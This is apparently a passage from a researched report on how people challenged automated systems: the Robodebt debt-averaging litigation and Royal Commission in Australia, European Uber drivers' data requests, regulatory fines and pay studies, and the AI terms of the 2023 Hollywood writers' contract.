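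The department then recalculated Masterton's debt from her actual income and dropped it in May, as the hearing approached. Courts seldom rule on a question that no longer affects the parties, and Masterton no longer had a debt for the judge to declare invalid. The University of Sydney (2023) says that the government "gamed" the challenge. A government can do this with each new applicant, cancelling one debt at a time, which gives that applicant what she needed but leaves everyone else without a ruling.

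The department had quickly accepted Masterton's evidence, a sworn statement from her solicitor. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, was incredulous. She said the statement was second-hand, and so worth even less than a recipient phoning to say that she had declared her income correctly. She thought such a call would have had almost no chance of succeeding against the scheme, a view that gave InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube's chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023) its title.

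Victoria Legal Aid had a second client, Deanna Amato, a local government worker. Centrelink had sent eight letters about a debt of A$2,754 to her old address. She was no longer on benefits, so she did not have to tell Centrelink she had moved. She first heard of the debt in January 2019, when she learned that Centrelink had taken her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she went to court in June, Centrelink asked her former employer and her bank for her real earnings and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019).

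Centrelink cancelled the rest of the debt and returned the refund. Cancelling the debt had ended Masterton's case, but here the court still had a dispute to decide because the government would not pay interest on the money it had held. The interest eventually came to A$92.

Amato's lawyers served their legal arguments on 11 November 2019. On 19 November news broke that the department would stop raising debts from averages alone, and the government confirmed that it had made the change after legal advice about the pending cases. On 25 November the government conceded in a letter to the court that Amato's debt, the 10 per cent penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. Two days later the court made orders that both sides had agreed to.

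Because the parties agreed, no judge heard argument on averaging or wrote reasons about it, and the orders formally concerned only Amato's debt. But the government could hardly admit that averaging was no basis for her debt and keep defending it for hundreds of thousands of others. In its February 2020 defence to a class action begun on 19 November, the government no longer argued that averaging could support a debt.

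The department gave way before the court had ruled, which suggests that the prospect of a judgment changed the policy. Greggery says that the Royal Commission found practically everything else had failed to stop the scheme. The earlier warnings still mattered, because Amato's lawyers relied on much the same reasoning as Carney had in 2017. This time, though, the department faced a public hearing that it could not avoid by cancelling a debt.

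Amato's case also shows how a group can overcome the free-rider problem. By the end, her own stake was only A$92, which few people would pay lawyers to recover. A publicly funded service paid for the case, and the result helped everyone with the same kind of debt. In Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019), Amato said that learning how many others were suffering became a big reason for her to go ahead.

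### Why the class action settled without the full story

The class action sought money for everyone affected. Gordon Legal, a private firm, brought it in the name of Katherine Prygodicz and others, for a group that came to about 648,000 people. The firm worked on a no-win, no-fee basis and agreed to protect the applicants from paying the government's costs if they lost. Murphy thought the case could not have gone ahead without these terms.

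The class action's main claim was unjust enrichment, that the government had taken money it had no right to. To win on this claim, the applicants had to show that the debts had no legal basis, but not what any minister or official had known. They also claimed negligence, which Murphy considered weak. The government at first resisted paying everyone back, arguing that some people had been overpaid even if averaging could not prove it. In May 2020 it announced refunds for averaged debts.

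As documents emerged, the applicants' lawyers began to suspect that the government had done something worse than make a mistake. In June 2020 their barrister told the court that the papers gave some indication of misfeasance in public office. An official commits this civil wrong by knowingly or recklessly exceeding their powers, while knowing that harm is likely or being reckless about it. In August the lawyers tried to add allegations that the government had known the scheme was unlawful. Murphy refused because they had not given enough detail of the facts behind the allegations. In September he allowed a fuller version, which sought extra damages for knowing illegality but did not include a misfeasance claim. The parties settled in November, on the first day of the trial.

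When Murphy approved the A$112 million settlement in June 2021, he wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they had actually known the scheme was unlawful, citing the saying that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. On the material before him, the terms were very favourable. The government had already refunded A$707.9 million, so the applicants mainly stood to win interest on that money. It would have made little sense to risk that at trial to learn more about what officials had known.

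The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* told group members that they had lacked access to the missing evidence because it was not relevant to the claim made in the class action. According to The New Daily (2025), their lawyers complained that the government had not made it available. The court's explanation fits the original claims better than the final ones, since the September amendments made what officials knew relevant. However, those amendments came only two months before the trial, and a party can usually keep its own legal advice confidential.

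The applicants needed evidence before the court would let them allege knowledge, but they had a right only to documents relevant to what they had already alleged. Their search for evidence ended when the case settled.

### What the Royal Commission could find out

A Royal Commission is a public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. It can ask questions without having to prove a claim, which the class action could not do. When Greggery felt too unprepared to start the hearings on time, Holmes told him, "It's an inquiry. We aren't supposed to know everything." The government handed over more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reproduces part of the final report. Many of the documents had not come out in the class action.

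The Royal Commission's July 2023 report traced the 2014 legal advice through the departments and showed how it had dropped out of the Cabinet proposal. It also brought together the unpublished tribunal rulings and the department's reasons for not appealing them. Robodebt had already ended, but the report changed the understanding of why it had lasted. It described officials who had received clear warnings and worked around them, rather than a careless department that needed clearer ones.

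Affected people cannot rely on getting an inquiry like this. This one followed a change of government, fulfilled an election promise and had a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It began seven years after the key decisions, when some witnesses said they could not remember and some notes no longer existed.

The royal commission also left the question of blame unsettled. It found that Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The national anti-corruption body has since found that he was not corrupt and blamed the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading, according to the news agency AAP.

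### The Knox appeal and the orders of June 2026

In September 2024, years after the deadline, group members Nathan Knox and David Mandell asked the Federal Court for permission to appeal against the approval of the 2021 settlement. They argued that no judge who had seen the Royal Commission's evidence would have found A$112 million fair. If the appeal succeeded, group members could return to court to claim misfeasance. A commercial litigation funder paid part of the cost in return for a share of any compensation.

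The appeal was due for a four-day hearing in August 2025, but the two sides settled at mediation in July. As a result, no court ruled on whether new evidence could reopen the old settlement, and no court has tried the misfeasance claim. The government did not admit liability. When Beach approved the new terms, he wrote that misfeasance is hard to prove, but that the case was stronger for the period after 2017, when officials continued the scheme despite its obvious problems. He based this view largely on the Royal Commission's report, without the cross-examination a trial would have involved.

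His orders of 23 June 2026 set aside the 2021 approval and required the government to pay A$475 million in compensation. People who had paid towards an averaged debt can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, unless a later recalculation showed that they had owed at least as much as the government took. People excluded by that recalculation, and those who never paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them some other loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to a larger payment.

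The orders also admitted a new group, people with a recognised psychiatric illness following the death of someone close to them, where a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving Robodebt notices, had campaigned in the litigation, and Beach thanked them for their courage, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*.

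One large group of people receives no money. They answered the first letter with payslips or bank statements, and the department calculated their debts from their real income. Their lawyers had argued in the first case that an unlawful threat had tainted the whole process. Murphy thought that claim would probably fail, and Beach accepted that the new settlement could leave this group out too. All of the roughly 648,000 group members had received a Robodebt letter, but not all of them had an averaged debt, and some did owe money.

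### Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation

Press reports often put the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. The New Daily reached its figure of nearly A$2.43 billion by adding the two settlements to revenue the government had expected but gave up. Adding the settlements to the A$1.763 billion of unlawful debts gives almost the same result. But much of that debt was never collected, and the money that was collected was refunded to the people who had paid it.

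| Amount | What it is | Compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| At least A$1.763 billion | Unlawful debts that the government claimed and later withdrew | No |
| About A$751 million | The part of those debts that it collected from about 381,000 people and agreed to refund | No, a return of their own money |
| A$112 million | The 2021 settlement, including legal costs | Yes, after costs, mainly for the time the government had held the money |
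| A$475 million | The compensation fund that Beach approved in June 2026 | Yes, less A$35 million for the litigation funder and some smaller sums |
| Up to A$73.5 million | Legal and administrative costs of the new settlement | No |

Official statements have sometimes failed to distinguish the refunds from the settlement money. *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland's announcement of the 2025 agreement, described the first settlement as made up of "interest and repayments of wrongfully raised debts". Murphy's judgment treats the refunds as a separate programme and the A$112 million as additional to them.

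About a third of group members registered for money from the new settlement before the deadline. According to *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones to begin in mid-2028.

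## What have drivers' protests, data requests and lawsuits shown about platform algorithms?

People who received Robodebt notices could use old payslips to redo the calculation and find the mistake. Ride-hailing drivers can rarely do this, because the platform keeps the formula and many of the figures that go into it. European drivers have spent years trying to get both, mainly from Uber. Their strikes drew attention and led to one quick change to the app. In a decision Uber is appealing, a regulator later found that software had cut drivers off without anyone checking. Researchers using drivers' own data found that Uber now takes a larger share of the more expensive fares. Whether it also pays individual drivers according to what they will accept is still disputed.

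### How the software assigns, pays and removes drivers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. Uber's app offers a driver a trip, showing the destination and the pay, and the driver accepts or refuses. Pay in Britain used to depend on the time and distance of the trip, and Uber took a fixed share of the passenger's fare, at first 20 per cent and later 25. Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance that either person will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

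The software also tracks passengers' ratings and flags suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Either can lead to deactivation, which shuts a driver out of the app temporarily or permanently.

Under the old formula, a driver who knew the fare could check the pay. Now a driver offered £14.20 can't tell whether that is 71 per cent of a £20 fare or 75 per cent of a fare of about £18.93, because the app does not show the fare and Uber forbids drivers to ask passengers about it. Waiting is even harder to interpret. One driver told the Oxford researchers about wondering, during a quiet spell after turning down work, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" That could be the reason, but there might also be fewer passengers or more drivers nearby.

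Even with a full set of his own records, a driver cannot tell whether a rule treats him worse than other drivers. PersonalData.IO and Hestia.ai's *Rapport de transparence de Uber* (2024) examined the data of Guillaume Lemoine, who drove in the canton of Geneva between 2017 and 2022. It found inconsistencies between the different sources of his data, and different rewards for the same amount of work in Uber's points scheme. But one driver's records contain only the offers he received, so he would need other drivers' records to make the comparison.

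### What the French strikes achieved

In November 2019 drivers in France went on strike and occupied some of Uber's offices. The immediate cause was a change to the app. According to The Connexion, drivers said the app now logged them out automatically if they refused a trip, and that they had to explain themselves to Uber before they could log back in. In a statement included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2019), Uber called this "a procedural change to improve the quality of service". It said the effect on its 30,000 drivers in France had been minimal and that it had already gone back to the previous system.

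That result came quickly, partly because the rule was easy to see. Drivers who refused a trip found themselves logged out and could compare notes with others the same day, so they did not need anyone's data to work out what had happened.

Their other complaints were harder to trace to a cause. Brahim Ben Ali, who led the strike, also objected to "undignified" prices, "abusive logouts" and people driving under Uber's brand without a licence. A driver quoted in Vice's *We spoke to Uber drivers who have taken over the company's offices* wanted to be paid for the time it takes to reach a passenger, with a minimum of €5 if it took more than ten minutes. Ben Ali's union called another strike for 6 March over higher commissions, the lack of a minimum payment and suspensions for repeated refusals, according to The Connexion's *Ride share apps in France such as Uber and Kapten*.

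An overseer reading these lists would learn that many drivers were angry about money and about losing access to work, but not why earnings were low. Journalists also had a reason to ask Uber about the drivers' anger. Uber's managers choose the commission and decide whether to pay for the drive to the passenger, and unlicensed drivers are an enforcement problem. The suspensions were the complaint most likely to concern an automated decision, one that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, but the strikers could not prove that no human was involved.

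### From one driver's suspicion to three fines

Ben Ali drove for Uber from 2015 to 2019, sometimes for 60 to 70 hours a week, and says he made less than €6 an hour. In Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*, he recalls seeing other drivers earn more and being unable to work out why. He also says that the app drew drivers towards areas with high prices, but that the high prices were gone by the time they arrived.

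He made data access requests, asking Uber for copies of the data it held about him. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives everyone the right to do this. By his account, Uber refused some requests and answered others only in part. After the 2019 protests, it disconnected him without explanation. He believed an algorithm had made the decision, but he had no records to prove it, and the timing fitted a manager's decision just as well.

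Ben Ali took the matter to CNIL, France's data protection authority. He then met Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who had founded PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers obtain their data. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint with CNIL for more than 170 drivers, and it added to this in 2021. PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) dates the complaint to 2019, perhaps because Ben Ali's own efforts began earlier.

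Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so CNIL passed the case to the Dutch data protection authority, which had also investigated the childcare benefits office. The Dutch investigation of Uber began in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. It led to three fines.

| Date of decision | Fine | What the authority found | About automated decisions? |
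|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Uber made it too hard for drivers to obtain and understand their data | No |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards | No |
| 17 August 2026 | €824.99 million | Software deactivated drivers with no human involvement, and Uber told them too little about it | Yes |

The first fine was for the kind of obstacle that Ben Ali had met. CNIL's *UBER* (2024) explains that Uber had not supplied the data in an accessible format, had given drivers information about its use in English, and had made the request form too hard to reach in the app. LDH (2024) quotes the Dutch authority's reasoning that people who don't know what happens to their data can't tell whether they are at a disadvantage and can't defend their rights. CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024) says the second fine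 concerned transfers between August 2021 and November 2023, not how the software treated drivers. Some reports add the three fines together, which overstates the fines based on the authority's conclusions about algorithms by €300 million.

The third decision covers events from 2018 to 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says that the system deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". With few exceptions, the GDPR bans purely automated decisions that affect people this seriously.

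Uber rejects the finding and calls the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and one of the two grounds, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published its own total.

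The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, so the size of the fine doesn't indicate the number of drivers either. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4 per cent of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion, and the fine comes to about 1.85 per cent. None of the fine compensates the drivers, and PersonalData.IO is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation. Uber has appealed and is still contesting the two earlier fines. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirmed that there was no final judgment.

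If the decision stands, it supports part of what the strikers said about "abusive logouts", but it does not settle every driver's case. Ben Ali lost his account after leading protests, and neither CNIL's summary nor the Board's links the loss to a fraud flag or a low rating.

The complaint's effect on Uber's behaviour is also uncertain. The Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations. But the period the authority examined ended in 2022, before it had issued any of these fines, so the fines may not have been the reason. The investigation and lawsuits by other drivers were already under way by then.

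### What the Amsterdam courts ordered Uber to reveal

In July 2020 a union of British drivers went to an Amsterdam court, rather than a regulator, to make Uber hand over data. According to Fortune (2020), the drivers' side alleged that Uber kept secret profiles of drivers, with categories such as "negative attitude" and "inappropriate behavior". Uber told the Guardian that its privacy team worked hard to give people the data they were entitled to.

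Four drivers, three British and one Portuguese, brought another case that October over their dismissals, as The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020) reported. Uber replied that humans had been involved in the decisions. This raises a harder issue than the French complaint did, because there the authority found no human involvement. If an employee approves whatever the software flags, a person has formally made the decision but may have contributed nothing to it.

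On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court decided from the facts that the human reviews were only a symbolic act. It also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. Uber had to explain which factors went into a dismissal and, in general terms, how much weight each one carried.

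Six months later the district court found that Uber had not done so for two of the drivers. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which had backed the case, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber supplied only more detail about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000 after 146 days of delay and was still rising. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model".

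She may have been optimistic in thinking the penalties could give Uber enough reason to comply. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €122 million a day, and a company that sees its formula as a commercial secret might pay €4,000 a day for a long time to protect it.

The court order was also narrow, because it entitled particular drivers to an explanation of their own dismissals. Such explanations are valuable to those drivers but do not show how a system treats drivers in general. Somebody has to combine many people's records to show that.

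### What 1.5 million trips revealed about pay

Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes data access requests on behalf of gig workers. They obtained records volunteered by 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data usually arrived as 40 to 45 separate files. A session with 15 drivers helped the researchers decide what to measure.

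The study's hourly pay figures depended heavily on which time counted as work. Uber counts the time from when a driver sets off to collect a passenger until the drop-off. A British employment tribunal had also counted time spent logged in and ready for the next job, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021, when it ruled that Uber's drivers were workers and not independent contractors. Between 2020 and 2024, the drivers in the study averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

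| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay including waiting, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay excluding waiting, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

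Between the year before dynamic pricing and the year after, drivers' pay including waiting time fell by about 14 per cent, but pay excluding waiting time fell by only 3 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits between jobs, and in most months since 2023 the drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. The pricing software may have contributed to the longer waits, for example if higher prices put passengers off, but drivers in the session blamed recruitment, and one spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". Uber does not pay for waiting, so extra drivers cost it very little. If recruitment was the cause, the harm came mainly from a management decision, and a better pricing formula would not have prevented it.

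The figures for Uber's share help to explain why the company and its drivers disagree so sharply. Uber says its share has stayed about the same, and the unchanged mean supports that. But the mean counts every trip equally, so it can stay the same while drivers receive a smaller share of total fares. For example, if a driver receives £9.50 of a £10 fare and £22 of a £40 fare, the driver's shares are 95 per cent and 55 per cent, which average 75 per cent. Yet the driver gets £31.50 of the £50 total, or 63 per cent, compared with £37.50 under the old fixed rate.

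In the study's data, Uber took a larger share of the fare on more expensive trips, sometimes above 50 per cent, while on some other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. As a result, the amount it kept per hour of driving rose by 38 per cent between January 2020 to February 2022 and March 2023 to October 2024. The study describes its pay comparison, but not this one, as adjusted for inflation, and British prices rose quickly between the two periods, so part of the increase may be inflation.

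The effects also varied between drivers. Of the 114 whose data covered both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Judging only by their own pay, any of the 21 could honestly have reported that nothing was wrong.

The finding on predictability is weaker. The researchers trained simple statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as its distance and time of day. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, 0 meant no better than guessing the average, and a negative score meant worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The researchers concluded that drivers' experience from before dynamic pricing had lost much of its value.

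Some of their other results don't fit that conclusion. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. If the new system had made old patterns useless, those models should also have failed. A score as low as −54 may instead reflect a fault in one year's records, since the researchers found that Uber had changed the contents of some data fields in February 2022. Models trained on 2023 trips also predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers may eventually be able to learn the new patterns.

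The study's 258 drivers were volunteers out of about 100,000 in the UK, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be more likely to have had trouble with Uber. The sample roughly matched other estimates of the workforce in age and sex, but its earnings could still differ. Comparing one year with the next also can't separate the effects of dynamic pricing from those of other changes, such as in passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Binns and colleagues acknowledge this problem for pay, waiting and predictability. It doesn't apply to the varying share, because that follows directly from dropping the fixed commission and the trips come from Uber's own records.

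### Does Uber pay each driver a personal rate?

In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange began a much larger case at the Amsterdam district court, on behalf of about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, the group alleges that Uber breaks data protection law by using automated decisions and profiling to set pay and allocate jobs, and by training AI models on drivers' data. It seeks damages and an order to stop these practices. Drivers say the software has offered the same job to different people at different rates, and they fear it learns the lowest pay each of them will accept.

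Uber categorically denies this. It says it does not adjust the price of a trip according to a driver's behaviour, and that a driver's history of accepting or refusing trips does not affect pay offers. It says fares depend on details of the trip, such as duration and destination, and that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for trips that drivers find unattractive.

The drivers' side can point to a remark by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a call with investors about its results for late 2023. He spoke of directing different trips to different drivers according to "behavioral patterns that they're showing us", and of offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Most of this is about which driver gets which trip, while Uber's denial is about how much a trip pays, so both could be accurate. "The right price" is harder to reconcile with the denial, but a remark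 to investors is weak evidence of how the software works.

The Oxford study found that drivers whose pay held up had accepted a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered. This might mean that the software favours drivers who rarely refuse, or simply that accepting more trips leaves less unpaid waiting. The finding gives little support to the fear that the software pays less to those who accept most readily. Settling the question would require comparing offers for the same trip made to different drivers at almost the same moment, including offers they refused. Uber is in the best position to supply those records, and a court can order it to do so.

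### Refusing low-paid jobs together

Drivers can also try to change what the software does by changing the data it receives. If enough of them refuse a badly paid trip, the platform has to offer more or leave the passenger waiting. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Living artefact of collective action cases* lists 30 examples from workplaces where algorithms manage people.

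Refusal campaigns have a severe free-rider problem. If the software offers an £8 trip to ten drivers in turn and raises the price only when all ten refuse, one driver who needs the money can keep the price at £8 by accepting. Drivers in the Oxford session expected newer colleagues to accept such offers, and some suspected that the software would send fewer offers to anyone who refused too often. The French log-out rule of 2019 had penalised refusal openly. The platform's data show the effect of a refusal campaign but not the complaint behind it, just as when drivers go offline together.

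### Bargaining over deactivation in Massachusetts

Drivers in Massachusetts are now trying to negotiate the rules directly. In spring 2026, the state certified the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 Uber and Lyft drivers. Contract talks began in August, and the union held a rally on 17 November. In *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*, Solis (2026) reports that the two sides have tentatively agreed on grievances and arbitration but disagree about what should happen before the companies deactivate an account.

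Some of the complaints are about software errors. The union's principal officer, Mike Vartabedian, says the app has locked out drivers because they had the same name as someone else. Other drivers say they failed its facial recognition check after shaving, or after taking the photo outside instead of in the car. Engineers could test for and fix faults like these without a contract.

The main dispute is about procedure. Drivers want a chance to challenge a deactivation, and they would need one even if the software rarely made mistakes, because anyone it wrongly locked out would still lose income. Lyft says drivers should have "meaningful recourse" but that it must be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns. A compromise might depend on the reason for the deactivation, allowing immediate suspension for an allegation of assault but not for a failed photo check.

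The negotiators have not yet discussed pay. The Oxford results suggest that a higher rate per trip would not be enough if drivers then spent more of the day waiting unpaid. No change to the app can resolve drivers' legal status either. The Massachusetts drivers are bargaining as contractors, while in Britain it took a Supreme Court ruling on status to establish that waiting for the next job counts as work.

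## What did the Hollywood writers' strike tell studios about AI?

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike over software that the studios had barely begun to use, whereas the Massachusetts drivers are bargaining over software that has already locked some of them out of work. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, stopped work for 148 days from 2 May 2023. Coyle (2023) counted the strike among the first big labour disputes over generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

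Much of what the writers said about AI was prediction. In the first week of the strike, Danny Strong, the creator of *Dopesick*, said ChatGPT was a terrible writer but this could change. According to Fortune (2023), screenwriters thought studios might use AI to generate a rough first draft from a short prompt, then pay a writer a lower rate to improve it.

The lower rate would come from the writers' own contract, under which revising a script pays substantially less than writing the source material, as *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains. A studio could save money with an AI draft even if the writer had to redo nearly all of it. The writers were warning of a risk, whereas people who received Robodebt notices were reporting a system that had already failed. The writers were also warning of a conflict of interest between studios, which would keep the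 savings, and writers, who would lose the fees.

### How AI joined the list of demands

In *My history with AI* (2023), the screenwriter John August, who sat on the guild's negotiating committee, traces the demand to well before ChatGPT. He describes seeing an early AI writing tool in August 2021. In June 2022 a data scientist showed him film scenes generated with an early version of OpenAI's software. The scenes were worse than a first-year film student's, but the people making them were working with a producer who had signed the guild's contract. August could not tell who would get the writing credit for such a script, so he called the guild's staff.

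His concern was that the contract did not clearly cover a script without a human author, not how well the software wrote. He saw this gap because he knew the contract closely. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found similarly close knowledge among other workers, but his was knowledge of the rules around the system.

In November 2022, some committee members wondered whether it was too early to raise AI. According to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Presents Pattern of Demands for Studio Contract to Members*, the list of demands that guild members approved before the talks had one line on AI, alongside items on weekly pay and lists of arbitrators. The guild negotiated its contract every three years, and August argued that the studios' use of AI would be much harder to change by the next round.

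AI was still a small part of the dispute when the strike began, and it came last among the disputed items in the table of proposals that the WGA (2023) published on 1 May. The table starts with minimum pay, where the guild wanted rises of 6, 5 and 5 per cent over three years and the studios offered 4, 3 and 2. The guild also wanted a minimum number of writers on each television series, guaranteed weeks of work, and higher residuals, the payments writers receive when a company reuses their work. Streaming services paid the same residual for a hit as for a failure, and the guild wanted writers to receive more for popular shows. It put the value of its proposals at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million.

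### From refusal to agreement

The guild proposed that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that companies could not use its output as source material, and that they could not train AI on work covered by the contract. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services, rejected all three terms and offered annual meetings about new technology. According to August, the studios said in negotiations that the technology was new and that they did not want to limit their future use of it.

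The studios' public position was softer. AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023) argued that AI needed much more discussion, partly because writers wanted to use it too. It also noted that the existing contract defined a writer as a person, so AI could not receive a writing credit. The point about credit was fair, but it did not settle what a studio would have to pay someone to rewrite an AI draft.

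On 11 August, 102 days into the strike, the studios conceded this and most of the guild's other points on AI. Under the offer, which the AMPTP (2023) later made public, an AI draft would not reduce a writer's pay or credit, and companies would disclose such drafts to the writer and would not force writers to use AI. The offer did not cover training. In WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023), the negotiating committee acknowledged real movement on AI but objected that the studios still refused to regulate the use of writers' work to train AI.

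The parties settled in late September without resolving the training dispute. The studios had offered most of the final AI terms six weeks earlier, so the dispute over AI drafts cannot explain why the strike lasted that long. In August the guild was also still fighting over staffing, guaranteed rewrites for screenwriters and access to viewing figures. Bawn's point that a sacrifice makes a complaint more credible applies to writers who gave up nearly five months of work, but they did so for all their demands, so an outsider could not have used the length of the strike to work out how strongly they felt about AI.

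### What happens when a studio hands over an AI draft

The AI terms are in Article 72 of the contract, which the WGA (2023) published in full. They are based on the principle that AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer. AI-produced text is therefore not "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and stories that earn writers pay and credit.

In one of the contract's examples, a studio gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay and tells her to rewrite it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the minimum fee is $100,000 for a screenplay and $35,000 for a rewrite, and that a writer who starts with no assigned material gets $10,000 extra. If the AI draft counted as assigned material, the studio could pay her $35,000. Under Article 72, it has to ignore the draft and pay her at least $110,000.

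The studio must also tell her that AI produced the draft. The draft does not count as source material when the guild decides her credit, and it cannot make her lose "separated rights", a group of rights in original stories that includes payments for sequels. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise her script, he gets the ordinary $35,000 and her script counts towards the credits. The two writers cost at least $145,000, the same minimum as if she had started without a draft.

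The studio may still generate the draft, but doing so doesn't lower the minimum fees it must pay. The rule does less for a well-known writer who earns far more than the minimum, since the studio can try to bargain her fee down towards it. It also does little for television writers paid by the week, who could lose income if an AI draft shortened the job. The staffing terms may protect them better. Carpenter reports in *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract* that once a studio has approved production, a series of 13 or more episodes must employ at least six writers, usually for 20 weeks.

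### What the terms let the guild see

A writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require her to use it to write. It can require her to use other AI software, such as a plagiarism checker. If the guild asks, companies must also meet with it at least twice a year to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

| 2023 term | What the guild can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
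| AI output does not reduce pay or credit | A writer disputes a fee or credit because the company counted an AI draft | Projects for which the company hires no guild writer |
| No compulsory use | A writer reports an order to use ChatGPT | Deadlines so short that writers feel they have to use it |
| Disclosure to the writer | A writer passes on what the company told her | AI drafts that the company does not label |
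| Company consent to a writer's own use | Little, because the request goes to the company | How many writers use AI, and for what |
| Rights over training reserved | Nothing directly | Which scripts developers have used |
| Meetings twice a year | Uses and plans that the company describes | Anything the company leaves out |

The disclosure rule is narrower than the guild's summaries suggest. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, says companies must disclose AI-generated notes. The contract requires disclosure when a company gives a writer AI-produced text and instructs her to use it as the basis for a script. Notes on a draft she has already written do not clearly fit that description, so an arbitrator might have to decide whether the rule covers them.

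The contract has another gap when a writer uses AI with the company's consent. It treats the resulting script as the writer's own literary material rather than AI output. If the company later hires a second writer to revise the script, it can pay that writer the rewrite fee and does not have to disclose the use of AI, even if AI produced much of the text.

The rule also applies only to AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited, so a company might avoid it by publishing an AI story online and then hiring a writer to adapt it. The contract forbids publishing to evade the rule, but the guild would have to prove that intent.

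The two sides agreed only that the law on AI training was unsettled and that each kept its rights, so the guild can argue that training violates writers' rights and the studios can dispute it. The contract does not ban companies from using writers to train AI, although Carpenter quotes a labour scholar, Susan Schurman, as saying that it does. Many of the companies that train AI took no part in the negotiations, because the guild bargains with studios, which deploy AI, and not with developers such as OpenAI. The studios also own the copyright in most scripts, so the guild has had to press them to act against developers.

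### What changed in 2026 without a strike

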